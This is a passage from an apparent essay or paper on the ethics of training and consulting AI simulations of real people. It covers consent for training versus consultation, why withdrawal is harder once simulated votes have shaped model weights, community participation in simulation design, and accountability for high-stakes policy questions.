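The interests of the people being simulated also matter. Someone who joined an online discussion about campus protests, or gave advice on Reddit, may never have agreed to have a simulation of them consulted indefinitely on questions about conscription. Even if the posts are public and the data licence allows reuse, that doesn't amount to permission to speak for the people who wrote them.

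A representativeness reward makes it harder to honor a person's withdrawal than answer-time consultation alone does. If a system only consults simulations while answering, the developer can delete the person's profile and the router will stop choosing it. But if the person's simulation has already voted during training, its votes have influenced the model's weights, and deleting the profile won't undo that. Developers should therefore obtain consent for training separately from consent for consultation, and explain the difference.

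Luo and colleagues set a higher standard than consent for simulations that inform policy. They want affected communities to help design the simulation, check it and interpret the results. They don't think it is enough to ask people to comment on a finished product, because by then someone else has decided which scenarios to run and what to measure. Under this standard, a representativeness reward would give young Germans a say in how the panel's questions describe conscription, how the developer groups opinions and which errors count as serious. They would also see the results in plain language and have a formal way to contest them.

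Their final precondition is accountability. The record should name the person or organisation responsible for each important choice, someone independent of whoever commissioned the simulation should validate the simulation, and people it harms should have a way to seek redress. In training, this would cover the choice of population, questions, voting rule and number of places on the slate, since that number determines which minorities can claim a place.

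These requirements would be excessive for a question about pizza toppings, but they seem much more reasonable for questions about conscription, abortion or immigration, particularly when many people use the assistant or officials rely on its answers. A developer who can't meet them could still train a model to cover the main arguments well and cite real polls, without claiming that its answers represent anyone.
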